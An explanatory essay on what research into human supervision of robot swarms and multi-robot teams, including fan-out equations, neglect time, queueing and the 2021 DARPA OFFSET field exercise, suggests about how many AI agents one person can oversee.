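# What research on supervising robot swarms can teach about overseeing large numbers of AI agents

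## Robot swarms, AI agents and the person who supervises them

A robot swarm is a large group of robots that follow simple local rules and produce a group behaviour, such as spreading out through a building or moving as a flock. Human-swarm interaction is the study of how people understand and direct swarms. It is part of a wider line of research, active since the early 2000s, on how one person can supervise many robots at once.

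People now do a similar job with AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans and uses software tools to carry out a task. A programmer might run three at the same time, and some teams of agents number in the hundreds or thousands. The supervisor is the person responsible for the robots or agents, and an AI that does this job is an "AI supervisor".

Roboticists have been running experiments on supervision for two decades, while people who run groups of AI agents have a few years of practice at most. Whether the robotics findings can safely be applied to AI agents depends on how similar robot swarms are to groups of agents, and in several respects they are not very similar.

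### What makes a group of robots a swarm

Şahin (2005), in *Swarm Robotics*, defined the field as the study of how to design large numbers of fairly simple robots so that a desired group behaviour emerges from the robots' local interactions with each other and their surroundings. "Emerges" means that no robot has a plan of what the group will do. The classic example is a computer graphics program that produces a flock without containing any description of one. Each simulated bird steers away from neighbours that come too close, matches the speed and direction of those nearby, and moves toward the middle of the birds around it.

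Şahin added five criteria for telling swarms from other groups of robots:

- The robots are autonomous and have bodies that can act on the world. A network of fixed sensors does not qualify.
- There are many of them, or at least the method of coordination would still work with many. Şahin thought it hard to justify a minimum, but expected most people to accept 10 to 20 robots as a swarm.
- They come in few types, with many robots of each type. Robot soccer teams mostly fall outside, because somebody gives each player its role before the match.
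- Each robot is weak relative to the task. Either it cannot do the job alone, as one ant cannot drag large prey to the nest, or a group does the job better. The robot itself may still be a complicated machine.
- The robots sense and communicate only over short distances. An engineer may broadcast a new program to all of them, but a global channel for coordinating them counts against the system, since coordination of that sort is unlikely to work in very large groups.

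These are measures of how far the word "swarm" applies, and Şahin warned against using them as a checklist. He wrote them down because he worried that new terms tend to become buzzwords that people attach to whatever they were already doing.

### What the supervisor of a swarm does

A swarm mostly runs itself, but *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), the first survey of the subject, gives three reasons for a person to supervise it. A person can notice where the robots' own rules fall short and compensate, may have information the robots cannot get, and can tell them when the mission's aim changes.

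All of this requires some grasp of what the swarm is doing and will do next. This is hard because a command changes the rules that individual robots follow, and its effect on the group appears only after the robots have interacted for a while. In one experiment described in the survey, people looked at a swarm scattered among obstacles and chose whether to tell it to disperse or gather so that it would cover as much ground as possible. They chose correctly about 60% of the time at first and 80% after 50 trials. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, so they began with almost no sense of how the swarm would behave and developed a fair one with practice.

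People can give a swarm commands in several ways. *Human-Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013) tested two of them with 32 people, who directed simulated swarms of 50 to 200 robots foraging for information. Participants could draw a box around some robots and switch them to another behaviour, or place a beacon on the map that switched any robot that came within range. Drawing boxes generally worked better, and its performance held up better as the swarms grew. On open maps, a simple autonomous swarm beat the human operators. On maps full of obstacles, the autonomous swarm did much worse while people performed about as well as before, so the operators were useful mainly where the swarm's built-in rules failed.

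One attraction of a swarm is that it should survive the loss of a few members, and a robot that stops completely often does little harm. *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, Tarapore and colleagues, 2018) explains that partly failed robots cause more trouble because they keep taking part. A robot with one dead motor may turn on the spot while its neighbours keep adjusting their movements to it. Faults are also hard to notice and tell apart, because a robot whose software has crashed cannot report the crash, and an onlooker may be unable to distinguish a robot that lost its sensors and got stuck against a wall from one whose motors died beside it. O'Keeffe and colleagues wanted swarms to diagnose themselves. Until swarms can do so reliably, a person has to do some of the work. Kolling's slides, *Human-Swarm Interaction* (which share a main title with the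 foraging experiment), list debugging among the operator's roles.

### AI agents and orchestrators

The computer scientist Ian Foster distinguishes an agent from an ordinary program by saying that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) describes an agent as having a goal, a memory that lasts from one step to the next, a set of actions it can take and observations it can make, and a component that works out what to do as it goes along. In today's agents that component is a language model, and nobody writes the steps in advance. For example, a user might ask an agent to find out why a web page loads slowly, and the agent would then read the code, run measurements, try a change and measure again.

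A language model that answers one question and retains nothing is not an agent under this definition. Neither is a classical swarm robot, at least if its rules are fixed before it starts. Roboticists call their robots "agents" anyway, so the word does not reliably mean the same thing in the two fields.

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a software developer with three coding sessions open. One agent builds a feature for the visible part of a website, another looks for a bug on the server, and a third writes tests. When the agent working on the bug asks for clarification, the developer answers while the other two carry on. When the website feature is ready, the developer reviews it and asks for a dark colour theme. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced users, eight of whom usually ran three sessions at once. They divide the developer's work into coordination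 (splitting up the job and deciding what depends on what) and monitoring (seeing which session has finished, stalled or needs an answer). They took both ideas from older research on supervising machines.

In that example the developer assigns the work. In other systems an orchestrator, which is itself an AI agent, assigns work to other agents and collects their results. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes an orchestrator working on a large body of mathematical proofs. It sorted the remaining work, gave each of three to five subagents its own files and instructions, and started them all together. As results came back, it merged the changes and checked that everything still fitted together. Nobody had told it to organise the work like this. A person who supervises such a system may deal mostly with the orchestrator rather than the agents below it.

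### Two meanings of "swarm"

The term "agent swarm" bears out Şahin's worry about buzzwords. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models act as orchestrators, defines an agent swarm as a hierarchy. One orchestrator plans the task, creates subagents during the work, and gives each its own role, language model, tools and instructions. It runs them in parallel and combines their results. Two subagents running at once are enough to count as a swarm if the task benefits from being split.

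This is close to the reverse of what Şahin had in mind, because control is centralized, the members differ by design, and none of them has a body. Such a system arguably does meet the criterion that members be relatively weak on their own. In SwarmBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 24 points across eight kinds of task when it worked alone, and 33 when it orchestrated subagents.

Language models can be used to build something closer to a real swarm. In *LLM-Powered Swarms*, Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025) objected that people had appropriated the term "swarm" for systems such as OpenAI's Swarm, a framework in which agents coordinate through natural-language prompts, and they tested how far the likeness went. They rebuilt the flocking program so that a language model applied each of its three rules. With three simulated birds, five time steps and 30 runs, this took 1,350 prompts and 1,054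 seconds. Ordinary code took 3.5 seconds, and its birds were better at staying together without crowding. The speed of a 2025 model matters little here, but the experiment shows that it takes a lot of deliberate effort to get swarm behaviour from language models, and most systems now called "agent swarms" aim at something else.

AI agents are less like swarms than like the other multi-robot systems described in Kolling and colleagues' survey. The robots in those systems have explicit goals, make and carry out plans both individually and as a group, differ in their abilities and can take on different roles. In a rescue team, for example, each robot searches its own area for victims. In a swarm, by contrast, the group behaviour is not written down anywhere, and a robot on its own could probably achieve very little.

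*AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system in which a planning model first draws up a team, with a responsibility for each agent and a chain of supervision. Every piece of work then gets a written goal, an agent to carry it out, an expected result, and conditions that the result must meet before other agents may build on it. Despite its name, the system has all the features that Kolling and colleagues use to identify systems that are not swarms. Calling a group of AI agents a swarm is therefore no reason in itself to expect findings about robot swarms to apply to it.

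Kolling's slides also contain an opposing conjecture, placed beside a list of features that other multi-robot systems have: "Large-scale systems look like swarms." The slides give no argument for it, but a plausible one is that nobody can follow the goals and plans of each of a thousand members. The supervisor sees totals, patterns and a few oddities, however the members work internally. The same slide calls swarms simple and distributed "from the operator's perspective", which fits this reading.

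If that is right, swarms and large groups of AI agents are alike in how the supervisor sees them, but not necessarily in how they work. Findings about what people can take in from a display would then be more likely to apply to AI agents than findings about how a flock settles after a turn. Supervising a swarm can also become like supervising an ordinary team of robots. Kolling points out that this happens when an operator splits the swarm into several parts and gives each its own orders, because the operator then manages each part much like a single robot.

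### Four differences

Even the comparison with teams of robots that have goals and roles is imperfect. AI agents differ from the robots in most swarm experiments in four ways:

- They do different tasks. The robots in a swarm usually share one job, while one AI agent may write tests as another repairs a server.
- They occupy no physical space. An agent has no position, speed or distance from its neighbours, and what it acts on is files, web pages and programs.
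- They exchange messages in natural language. Swarm robots sense one another or pass on simple data such as a location or a heading, whereas AI agents send requests, explanations and reports in sentences.
- Many run on the same model. In their programming tests, Li and colleagues built each team from several copies of one agent running on one language model. Swarm robots often share a program as well, but each has its own sensors and motors.

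### A test for borrowing from robotics

It is safer to ignore the vocabulary and look at why a robotics result came out as it did. That takes three steps:

1. Name the mechanism that produced the result.
2. Name the condition that the mechanism needs.
3. Check, with evidence about AI agents, whether they meet the condition.

According to Kolling and colleagues' survey, an operator can direct any number of robots with a single action, such as drawing on a map the region they should search. The operator's effort then stays the same however many robots there are, which would make the span of control (how many robots or agents one person can supervise without performance falling below what is required) very large. This works because the robots settle everything else among themselves, and the survey states that they must be able to handle their interactions, such as avoiding collisions, without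 help. That condition isn't met when several robots must push one box and the operator has to coordinate them. Effort then grows faster than the number of robots, because the operator must also coordinate each new robot with the ones already there.

AI agents cannot collide, but two of them can edit the same file, and conflicting edits take a lot of work to reconcile. In the tensor network project, the orchestrator prevented this by giving each subagent separate files, so the condition held for that kind of conflict, and no person had to keep the agents apart. Most of the developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed had to do this themselves, and they put considerable effort into dividing up the work and isolating the sessions from one another. The robotics result applies fairly well to the tensor network project and badly to these developers' sessions, though both involve AI agents working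 in parallel on code.

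## Fan-out, an estimate of how many robots or agents one person can run

A supervisor can turn from one robot to another only if the first keeps doing useful work in the meantime. Fan-out is an estimate of span of control based on how long each robot works alone and how much of the supervisor's time it needs. Researchers can calculate it from those two times, or they can give a person more robots than anyone could handle and count how many stay busy. Computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah developed the basic equation in the early 2000s, and the best-known corrections since then have lowered its estimates.

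### Activity time divided by interaction time

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), defined fan-out as a ratio:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is the average time a robot makes effective progress after a command before it stops or receives a new one. Interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with one robot. Suppose a robot works for 15 seconds after each command, and each command takes the person 3 seconds. The person can set another robot working every 3 seconds, so five robots are working at any moment, and the fan-out is 5.

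Olsen and Wood could not measure interaction time directly, because most of it happens in the person's head. They divided it into four parts: looking over the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out what it should do next, and giving the command. Only giving the command leaves a clear trace on a computer, and in their experience it took up little of the total. They therefore measured fan-out and activity time, used the equation to calculate interaction time, and checked whether the results made sense.

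Participants used robots to search a simulated maze for ten targets, steering each robot by dragging a marker to where it should go. They had 18 robots, and the measured fan-out was the average number in motion. One type of robot drove straight towards its marker and stopped at any obstacle. Another bounced off obstacles, and a third planned a path around those within range of its sensors. All three had the same controls, so if the equation was right, they should have needed about the same interaction time. In early trials, some of the paid students didn't try very hard. Olsen and Wood then turned the trials into eight-person races with cash prizes, and the results were higher and more uniform.

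| Robot type | Share of maze blocked | Activity time | Measured fan-out | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 35% | 4.36 | 1.46 | 3.06 |
| Bounces off | 35% | 7.82 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Plans a path | 35% | 14.42 | 5.11 | 2.88 |
| Stops at obstacles | 22% | 4.99 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| Bounces off | 22% | 11.36 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Plans a path | 22% | 24.18 | 9.09 | 2.69 |

"Interaction effort" is activity time divided by measured fan-out. Olsen and Wood chose the name to avoid presenting the figure as an exact time. Interaction effort showed no statistically significant difference between robot types in either kind of maze, although fan-out ranged from about 1.5 to 9. This moderately supports the equation, but each set of races had only eight participants, and in the more open mazes the highest interaction effort was about a quarter above the lowest.

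When Olsen and Wood shrank the display so that people had to scroll around the maze, interaction effort rose by 25% to 46%, so it does seem to reflect how good the controls are. When they raised the robots' speed from the slowest setting to the fastest, the fan-out of the bouncing robots fell from 4.44 to 1.62, because fast robots got into trouble sooner. Interaction effort also fell, from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood attribute this to people spending less time checking on robots and switching between them when fewer are running. If so, interaction time rises with the number of robots, and using a time measured with one robot in the equation will give a fan-out estimate that is too high.

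### Neglect tolerance and the extra robot

Neglect tolerance is how long a person can leave a robot or agent alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. It appears as "neglect time" in the more familiar form of the equation, which Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, derived by fitting one time into another:

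fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

While one robot works alone, the number of interactions the person can have with other robots is neglect time divided by interaction time. Adding 1 for the original robot gives the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, got the same result from the share of a person's time each robot takes up. If each robot takes a sixth, the person can run six.

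For example, an AI agent that works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention has a fan-out of 20/4 + 1 = 6. If it needs 10 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 3. If the agent improves and can work alone for 40 minutes, but the result takes 8 minutes to review, the fan-out is still 6 because both times have doubled. Longer autonomous runs therefore don't necessarily let one person supervise more agents.

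Olsen and Goodrich made a similar point with an imaginary robot that takes orders in formal logic. It might work unaided for a long time, but writing the orders could take so much effort that the operator would be worse off. They also observed that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. The operator can then run more robots without necessarily getting more done.

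The two equations agree only if a robot keeps working while the person deals with it. Olsen and Wood connect them through the overlap between the robot's activity and the person's attention:

activity time = overlap × interaction time + neglect time

A car has an overlap of 1 because it is nearly always moving while the driver steers. An AI agent that stops and waits for an answer has an overlap of 0, so its activity time in the example is 20 minutes, and dividing by 4 gives 5 instead of 6. The supervisor can still serve six agents in turn, each on a 24-minute cycle. Each agent works for 20 of those 24 minutes, so 5 is the average number working while one gets attention.

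Neglect time also depends on what the supervisor is willing to accept. Crandall and colleagues had 40 students operate simulated robots while arithmetic problems and a second robot competed for their attention. After 30 seconds alone, robots following a list of waypoints still performed at about 40% of capacity. Robots that people steered by joystick, or told only what to do at the next junction, had dropped to zero or close to it. A supervisor who wanted more than 40% from the waypoint robots would have had to return sooner, and would have had a lower fan-out with exactly the same machines. (Some swarms do not fit this picture of decline at all, because they perform better if the operator lets them settle before giving a new command. This is neglect benevolence.)

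### Waiting time and queues

So far the supervisor in these equations notices every request at once and is free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a vehicle spends waiting for the operator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another vehicle or has not noticed that this one needs help. If the agent in the example waits 4 minutes each time, its fan-out falls from 6 to 3.5 (20/8 + 1).

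Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people, most with military or flying experience, to supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Each person did one half-hour session with 7 events that forced a change of plan and another with 13. Operators took 82 seconds on average to deal with a drone. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue for the operator's attention, but 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed that they needed it. In those unnoticed cases, the operator had typically forgotten to fire at a target and left a drone circling, or had let one fly into a dangerous area.

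With these waits included, the calculated fan-out for the busier session dropped by between 36% and 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The 36% drop came with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Operators struggled most with a version that warned of upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. They became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they missed drones that needed attention. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is shaky. Everyone had four drones, so the study didn't test how many drones a person could really handle, and the percentages only describe changes in a calculated limit.

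Adding waiting time to the denominator makes sense when the operator has failed to notice something. Cummings and Mitchell recorded this kind of waiting only while the operator was doing nothing else, so it used up the operator's time just as interaction did. Queues are different because the operator is busy helping another vehicle. If each agent in the example queues for 4 minutes, its cycle is 28 minutes. Seven agents would then keep the supervisor fully occupied, and on average five would be working, the same number as with six agents and no queue.

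Queueing therefore matters mainly where waiting does harm. A drone waiting for its operator keeps flying, perhaps towards a missile site. An AI agent that has stopped to ask a question may only delay its own work and anyone who needs the result. An agent that makes a mistake and keeps working is more like the drone, because it can go on changing files until somebody notices.

*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* uses mathematics and simulation to reach a more optimistic view of team size. It concludes that the largest team a person can manage is always at least as large as fan-out, and depends on how much neglect and interaction times vary and on the order in which the person serves the robots. In the simulations, replacing first come, first served with a better rule let the robots survey ground much faster. However, a good schedule is of little use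 if the operator has not noticed a robot's request.

Even an attentive supervisor will have trouble at the calculated limit. Six agents that each need 4 minutes in every 24 take up all of the supervisor's time, so any irregularity creates a queue. If the supervisor starts all six together and each runs for exactly 20 minutes, the first to be reviewed gets attention at once, the last waits another 20 minutes, and the average wait is 10. After that round the requests are evenly spaced, but only while run and review times stay constant.

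Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. If that figure applied to the supervisor in the example, the practical limit would be four agents, because four take up 67% of the supervisor's time and five would take up 83%.

Some evidence suggests that people benefit from running fewer robots. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had people search simulated buildings for bombs, either alone or in pairs. A harder version added sweeping the ground for mines. Each member of a pair ran over 35% fewer robots than a person working alone. In the harder version, members of pairs answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander and reported less mental effort. The researchers concluded that a lower fan-out need not mean worse performance, but their data on the main task support this less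 clearly. In the easier version, people in pairs found 3.56 bombs each, against 5 for those working alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but only eight people worked alone, so the result does not rule out a real difference.

The most direct way to find the limit is to add robots until the results stop improving. *How Many Robots Is Too Many?* (Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski, 2024) reviewed 35 non-military experiments with one person and several robots, and found that few had looked for this limit. Two that did proposed a limit of nine robots, and another found that performance levelled off at about six. These numbers come from particular robots and tasks, mostly search and rescue, and there is no reason to expect the same ones for AI agents.

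### What a robot can do and what its supervisor expects

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time as a property of the robot by putting it in a random place, giving it a random goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than people actually left robots alone. Videotapes showed people redirecting robots before they reached a dead end, and giving them short, easy goals because they didn't trust the robots with harder ones. Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which fitted the data better but depends on both what the robot can do and what the person lets it do.

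*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) replaces neglect time with two quantities, the time a robot can operate by itself and the time a person estimates it can. The robot's actual ability sets an upper limit, called the potential fan-out. Actual fan-out falls further below this limit as the person's estimate gets further from the robot's real ability. In the study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out, and the new model was more accurate.

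The older equations can illustrate why a wrong estimate lowers fan-out so much. Suppose the supervisor of the 20-minute agent believes it needs checking every 8 minutes, and each check takes 4. The fan-out is then 8/4 + 1, or 3, although checking every 20 minutes would allow 6. If the supervisor believes the agent can work for 40 minutes, the agent finishes or fails after 20 and waits for another 20. If the supervisor is idle during that wait, the waiting-time equation gives 20/(4 + 20) + 1, or about 1.8.

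To study this, researchers must know both what the robot can do and what the person thinks it can do. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a simulated escape room that records both and was probably used for the fan-out experiments. The player sends robots to collect keys and open a series of locks before time runs out. While dealing with a robot, the player estimates how long it will work alone. They cannot watch the robots continuously, and afterwards see only projected paths and countdown timers based on those estimates. The program can calculate the actual time from the robot's speed and the distance it must travel, and it counts the active robots every second. In a harder version, robots find their own way through traffic and accept several tasks at once, so their actual working time is less certain.

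*Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports that the model again did better than two older ones, this time in a new and less predictable setting. Perkins (2025) reports the same advantage across three experiments in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, written as a dissertation at the University of West Florida, and extends the model to commands sent to a whole group of robots. Perkins concludes that the number of robots a person can run depends on how well the person's pattern of attention matches what the robots can do, not on autonomy alone.

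Some of the improvement may come from having an extra measurement. But it also means that nobody can work out actual fan-out from a robot's specifications, and the same is probably true of AI agents. A new model that can work alone for twice as long will not help a supervisor who keeps checking it at the old intervals. The supervisor can learn to wait longer only by finding out where the agent tends to fail.

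### Do the assumptions hold for AI agents?

The basic equation applies to robots that are independent of one another and do similar tasks. It also uses average times, which are a good guide only if requests are fairly predictable, and it requires a way to tell when a robot's performance has dropped. AI agents often don't meet these conditions.

Crandall and colleagues call robots independent if no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. To test a case where this is not quite true, they measured neglect and interaction times with 13 people and used those times to predict how quickly a person with three robots could collect nine goals in a maze. Then 24 other people did the task. The predictions were mostly close, but in complicated mazes people with the less autonomous robots finished much sooner than predicted. Any robot could collect any goal, so people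 spread the robots out, waited for a goal to appear near one of them and ignored the rest.

Dependence between AI agents could help in a similar way, for example if one answer from the supervisor settles a question that several agents share. It can also create work that the equation leaves out. The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed put effort into keeping their coding sessions apart, and timing how long each agent needs attention would miss that effort because it doesn't belong to any single agent.

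Fan-out can overestimate how many agents one person can run when their tasks differ, even if the agents are independent. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues replace the single ratio with a check that each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with the others. Suppose one AI agent answers customer emails and needs a 1-minute decision after every 6 minutes alone. Another writes software for 60 minutes and then needs a 10-minute review. On average, the agents work alone for 33 minutes and then need 5.5 minutes of attention, which gives a fan-out of 7. But one person cannot run even these two without delay, because the email agent will need a decision within 6 minutes of the start of each review. The supervisor must then either interrupt the review or leave the email agent waiting.

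Interrupting the review also takes extra time, because the supervisor has to work out again what each agent is doing and what the problem is. Cummings and Mitchell count this as part of interaction time but could not measure it separately, because their software recorded which drone an operator had selected but not when the operator had caught up with its situation. According to Crandall and colleagues, a robot's performance may keep falling while the person catches up, so the person has to come back before it reaches the acceptable minimum. The drone operators were switching between vehicles with the same kind of job, but a developer who moves from a website's colours to a server fault also has to recall a different goal and a different body of code. If this adds 2 minutes to each 4-minute visit, the fan-out in the original example falls from 6 to 4.3.

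How predictable an AI agent's requests are depends on the work. An agent may run for an hour or stop after a minute because an instruction was unclear, so its average run time is a poor guide to when it will need the supervisor. Requests may also arrive together if the agents started together, or if they run on the same model and get stuck on the same thing. An orchestrator can handle some of these requests, as it did in the tensor network project, where the subagents' results did not queue up for a person. The supervisor's fan-out then depends on how often the orchestrator needs help and how long the combined result takes to check.

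The hardest condition to meet is that the supervisor can see how well each agent is doing. In Olsen and Wood's maze, a robot was active if it was moving, and anybody could see when it had touched a target. Even a robot's movement can mislead, since, as Olsen and Goodrich point out, a robot may be closing in on its target quickly while heading into a dead end. An AI agent has no movement to watch, and the fact that it is still running, or reports that it has finished, is weak evidence that its work is right. Counting the running agents would therefore overestimate fan-out, because the count would include agents that had gone wrong some time ago.

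The supervisor usually has to examine an agent's result to find out how it has done, and this review may take up most of the interaction time. How much greater autonomy helps depends largely on how review time grows with the length of the run. If every 5 minutes of an agent's work needs 1 minute of review, the fan-out is 6 however long the agent runs. Suppose instead that 2 of the 4 minutes in the original example are spent remembering what the agent was asked to do, and only the other 2 grow with the amount of work. A 40-minute run then needs 6 minutes of attention, and the fan-out rises to about 7.7. It rises further if software can check the result, as it can with a proof written in a formal language, because the person then has to check only that the agent proved the right statement.

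## One commander and 100 robots in the 2021 OFFSET field exercise

In the experiments behind fan-out, people mostly dealt with robots one at a time. OFFSET, a programme that the US military research agency DARPA ran from 2017 to 2021, tested giving orders to whole groups instead. DARPA wanted a small infantry unit to be able to send up to 250 air and ground robots into a city. The programme's manager, Timothy Chung, thought that methods for controlling one robot or five would not scale to 100 (Steinquest, 2021, *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*).

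The final exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in a mock town about 300 metres across with some 45 buildings. The robots had to find printed tags that stood for enemies, explosives, medics and pieces of intelligence, and read them with their cameras. Some tags came with a radio device that could take a robot out of the mission until a medic revived it. Northrop Grumman led one team and Raytheon BBN led the other. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) gives their combined total as more than 300 robots. The Raytheon team measured how hard its commanders were working.

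### Orders by named tactic

The Raytheon team's commander worked indoors, out of sight of the robots, and wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town. Directing the robots took four steps:

1. Before the mission, the team prepared a plan and tried it out in simulation. The plan split the town into regions, so that drones were less likely to collide on their way out and back, and set tasks for each region. The commander started a region's tasks by triggering one signal.
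2. For anything the plan did not cover, the commander chose a named tactic from a menu, such as surveying a building, cordoning it off or returning to the launch area.
3. A central program called the dispatcher picked nearby robots with the right equipment and sent each one its instructions. The robots then planned their own routes.
4. The display gave all the robots on one tactic the same colour and treated them as a group. Details of a single robot, such as its battery level, appeared only when the commander pointed at it.

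Walker, Hamell and colleagues (2023), in *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)*, describe a building survey in which four drones scan the walls and a fifth views the roof from above. The commander could order it with two clicks, one on the building and one on the tactic. The idea came partly from Playbook, an earlier system based on team sports. In Playbook, a supervisor calls a play, specifies as much of it as seems necessary, and leaves the rest to the automation.

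Under Şahin's criteria this was a poor example of a swarm, because the robots relied on a central program to coordinate them. The Northrop Grumman team's system had no central network hub, but Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues still think "multi-robot system" describes it more accurately than "swarm" (*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, 2023). OFFSET therefore resembles groups of AI agents more closely than most swarm experiments do.

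### Estimating the commanders' workload

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports data from two commanders over 12 shifts. Both were developers of the system and had been on the project since 2017. Each wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter measured the noise in the room. Neural networks from an earlier study used these measurements to estimate mental, physical, speech and listening workload. The combined estimate, updated every five seconds, ran from 0 to 100, and 60 or more counted as overload.

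The biggest gap in the measurements is visual workload, which Adams and colleagues expected to be one of the main demands on a commander. The headset had no eye tracker, so they used an average value from a model of a person supervising a single large drone. This estimate would not have detected visual overload in a commander struggling to follow a crowded display. The noise meter also kept failing, and they replaced the missing readings with random values based on the good ones.

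Stress probably pushed some estimates too high. It raises heart and breathing rates, which made a tense commander who was barely moving look physically busy. Because the estimates had errors in both directions, they are better evidence of when workload rose and fell than of how close the commanders were to their limits.

### Frequent overload in short bursts

Adams and colleagues report overload in 3.2% of 12,181 usable workload estimates. (The count was 377, which is 3.1%. They seem to have divided by the number of normal estimates.) Yet they write in their abstract that workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently". Both descriptions are accurate because the periods of overload were short. At five seconds per estimate, the commanders were overloaded for about half an hour in 17 hours, spread over eight of the 12 shifts. The longest unbroken stretch lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

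Some periods were much harder than the average suggests. On 16 November, with official visitors watching, the team tried to deploy every robot at once and keep as many as possible moving. The commander was overloaded in 16.2% of estimates during the first 35 minutes, and in 4.7% after the visitors left. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, but do not compare mistakes in overloaded and normal periods. A few minutes of overload could matter a lot if they come when something has gone wrong.

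The published counts allow a rough check on whether workload rose with the number of robots. The table covers the eight shifts that had one commander and a single planned number of robots. The last column is the commander's own rating of overall workload during the shift, also out of 100.

| Shift | Commander | Physical robots | Simulated robots | Estimates in overload | Own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
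| 11 Nov, 15:00 | 1 | 0 | 26 | 9.5% | 22 |
| 11 Nov, 16:30 | 2 | 0 | 26 | 0% | 28 |
| 18 Nov, 10:00 | 2 | 27 | 0 | 2.3% | 29 |
| 17 Nov, 14:00 | 1 | 31 | 0 | 0% | 27 |
| 11 Nov, 13:00 | 1 | 0 | 80 | 0.9% | 28 |
| 12 Nov, 08:30 | 2 | 55 | 25 | 3.3% | 37 |
| 13 Nov, 14:30 | 1 | 74 | 20 | 2.2% | 35 |
| 16 Nov, 10:00 | 2 | 91 | 30 | 7.7% | 44 |

The first row is odd because the shift with the most overload was the one its commander rated easiest. In the other rows, both measures tend to rise with the number of robots. But the commander with 80 simulated robots reported about the same workload as the commanders with 26 to 31 robots of either kind, and ratings were clearly higher only in shifts with more than 50 physical robots. Simulated robots carried out their orders automatically and could not get in each other's way. These results fit the idea that robots add to workload mainly by causing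 problems, though eight shifts with different missions and weather are too few to prove it.

### What set off the overload

Starting a prepared plan took little effort, however many robots it sent out. In the Oregon State University interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams explains that the commander's workload didn't change when launching a plan. It spiked while the commander prepared an additional tactic and dropped once the order went out.

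Choosing robots by hand was especially demanding. One commander described being "stuck in the mud" whenever the automatic choice was unreliable, with no attention left for anything else. Once, the dispatcher was assigning real and simulated drones to the same tactics, so the commander had to pick out the simulated ones individually, knowing that launching a real drone by mistake could endanger the crew outside.

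When dozens of drones launched from a small area, they blocked each other's paths. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) covers how to launch larger swarms by changing the layout of the launch area, the safe distance between robots and the mission plan. Commanders usually waited for the robots to clear a blockage themselves. On 16 November the commander stepped in early to keep the exercise moving for the visitors, and workload rose above the threshold within minutes. It reached its highest level of the exercise, about 70, while the commander tried to work out which drones were still blocked and whether returning drones had finished or been knocked out.

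The longest period of overload came on 17 November, when few robots were active. The mobile network kept failing while the commander tried to get orders through to 30 simulated robots. Later in that shift, the display stopped receiving the robots' positions just as some drones began falling in high wind. Colleagues were asking the commander to recall the drones, but this was impossible until the data came back. Both commanders also said that talking to colleagues added to their work, because they had to turn their attention away from the robots and then back.

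As failures mounted, the commander found it harder to keep commanding by tactic. Walker and colleagues write that later stages "often devolved into more low-level, individual tasking". Some jobs also needed precision, such as moving a ground robot close enough to a hazard to disable it. Single failures repeatedly took up the commander's attention, even though a swarm can in principle carry on when a few members fail.

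### Whether one person really supervised 100 robots

Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise 100 robots. The number is believable, though it partly depends on whether simulated robots count. In the first 35 minutes on 16 November, the commander sent out 74 different physical robots, and simulated ones brought the total to 103. The Raytheon team's largest group, with 140 physical robots in the launch area, had two commanders. Taranta and colleagues report 174 physical robots under one operator in the Northrop Grumman team, but they left a formal user study for later.

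"One person" needs more qualification. The Raytheon commander often received instructions from a colleague about which tactic to issue. Other people ran the dispatcher, watched for safety problems, changed batteries and revived drones. Taranta and colleagues divide the work of their own team into five roles:

- The swarm commander decides what the mission needs and changes the plan as it unfolds.
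- The swarm operator turns those decisions into tactics and sends them to the robots.
- The swarm health engineer watches the network and diagnoses faulty robots.
- The field operations officer organises launch, recovery, repairs and safety.
- Field support staff handle the robots on the ground.

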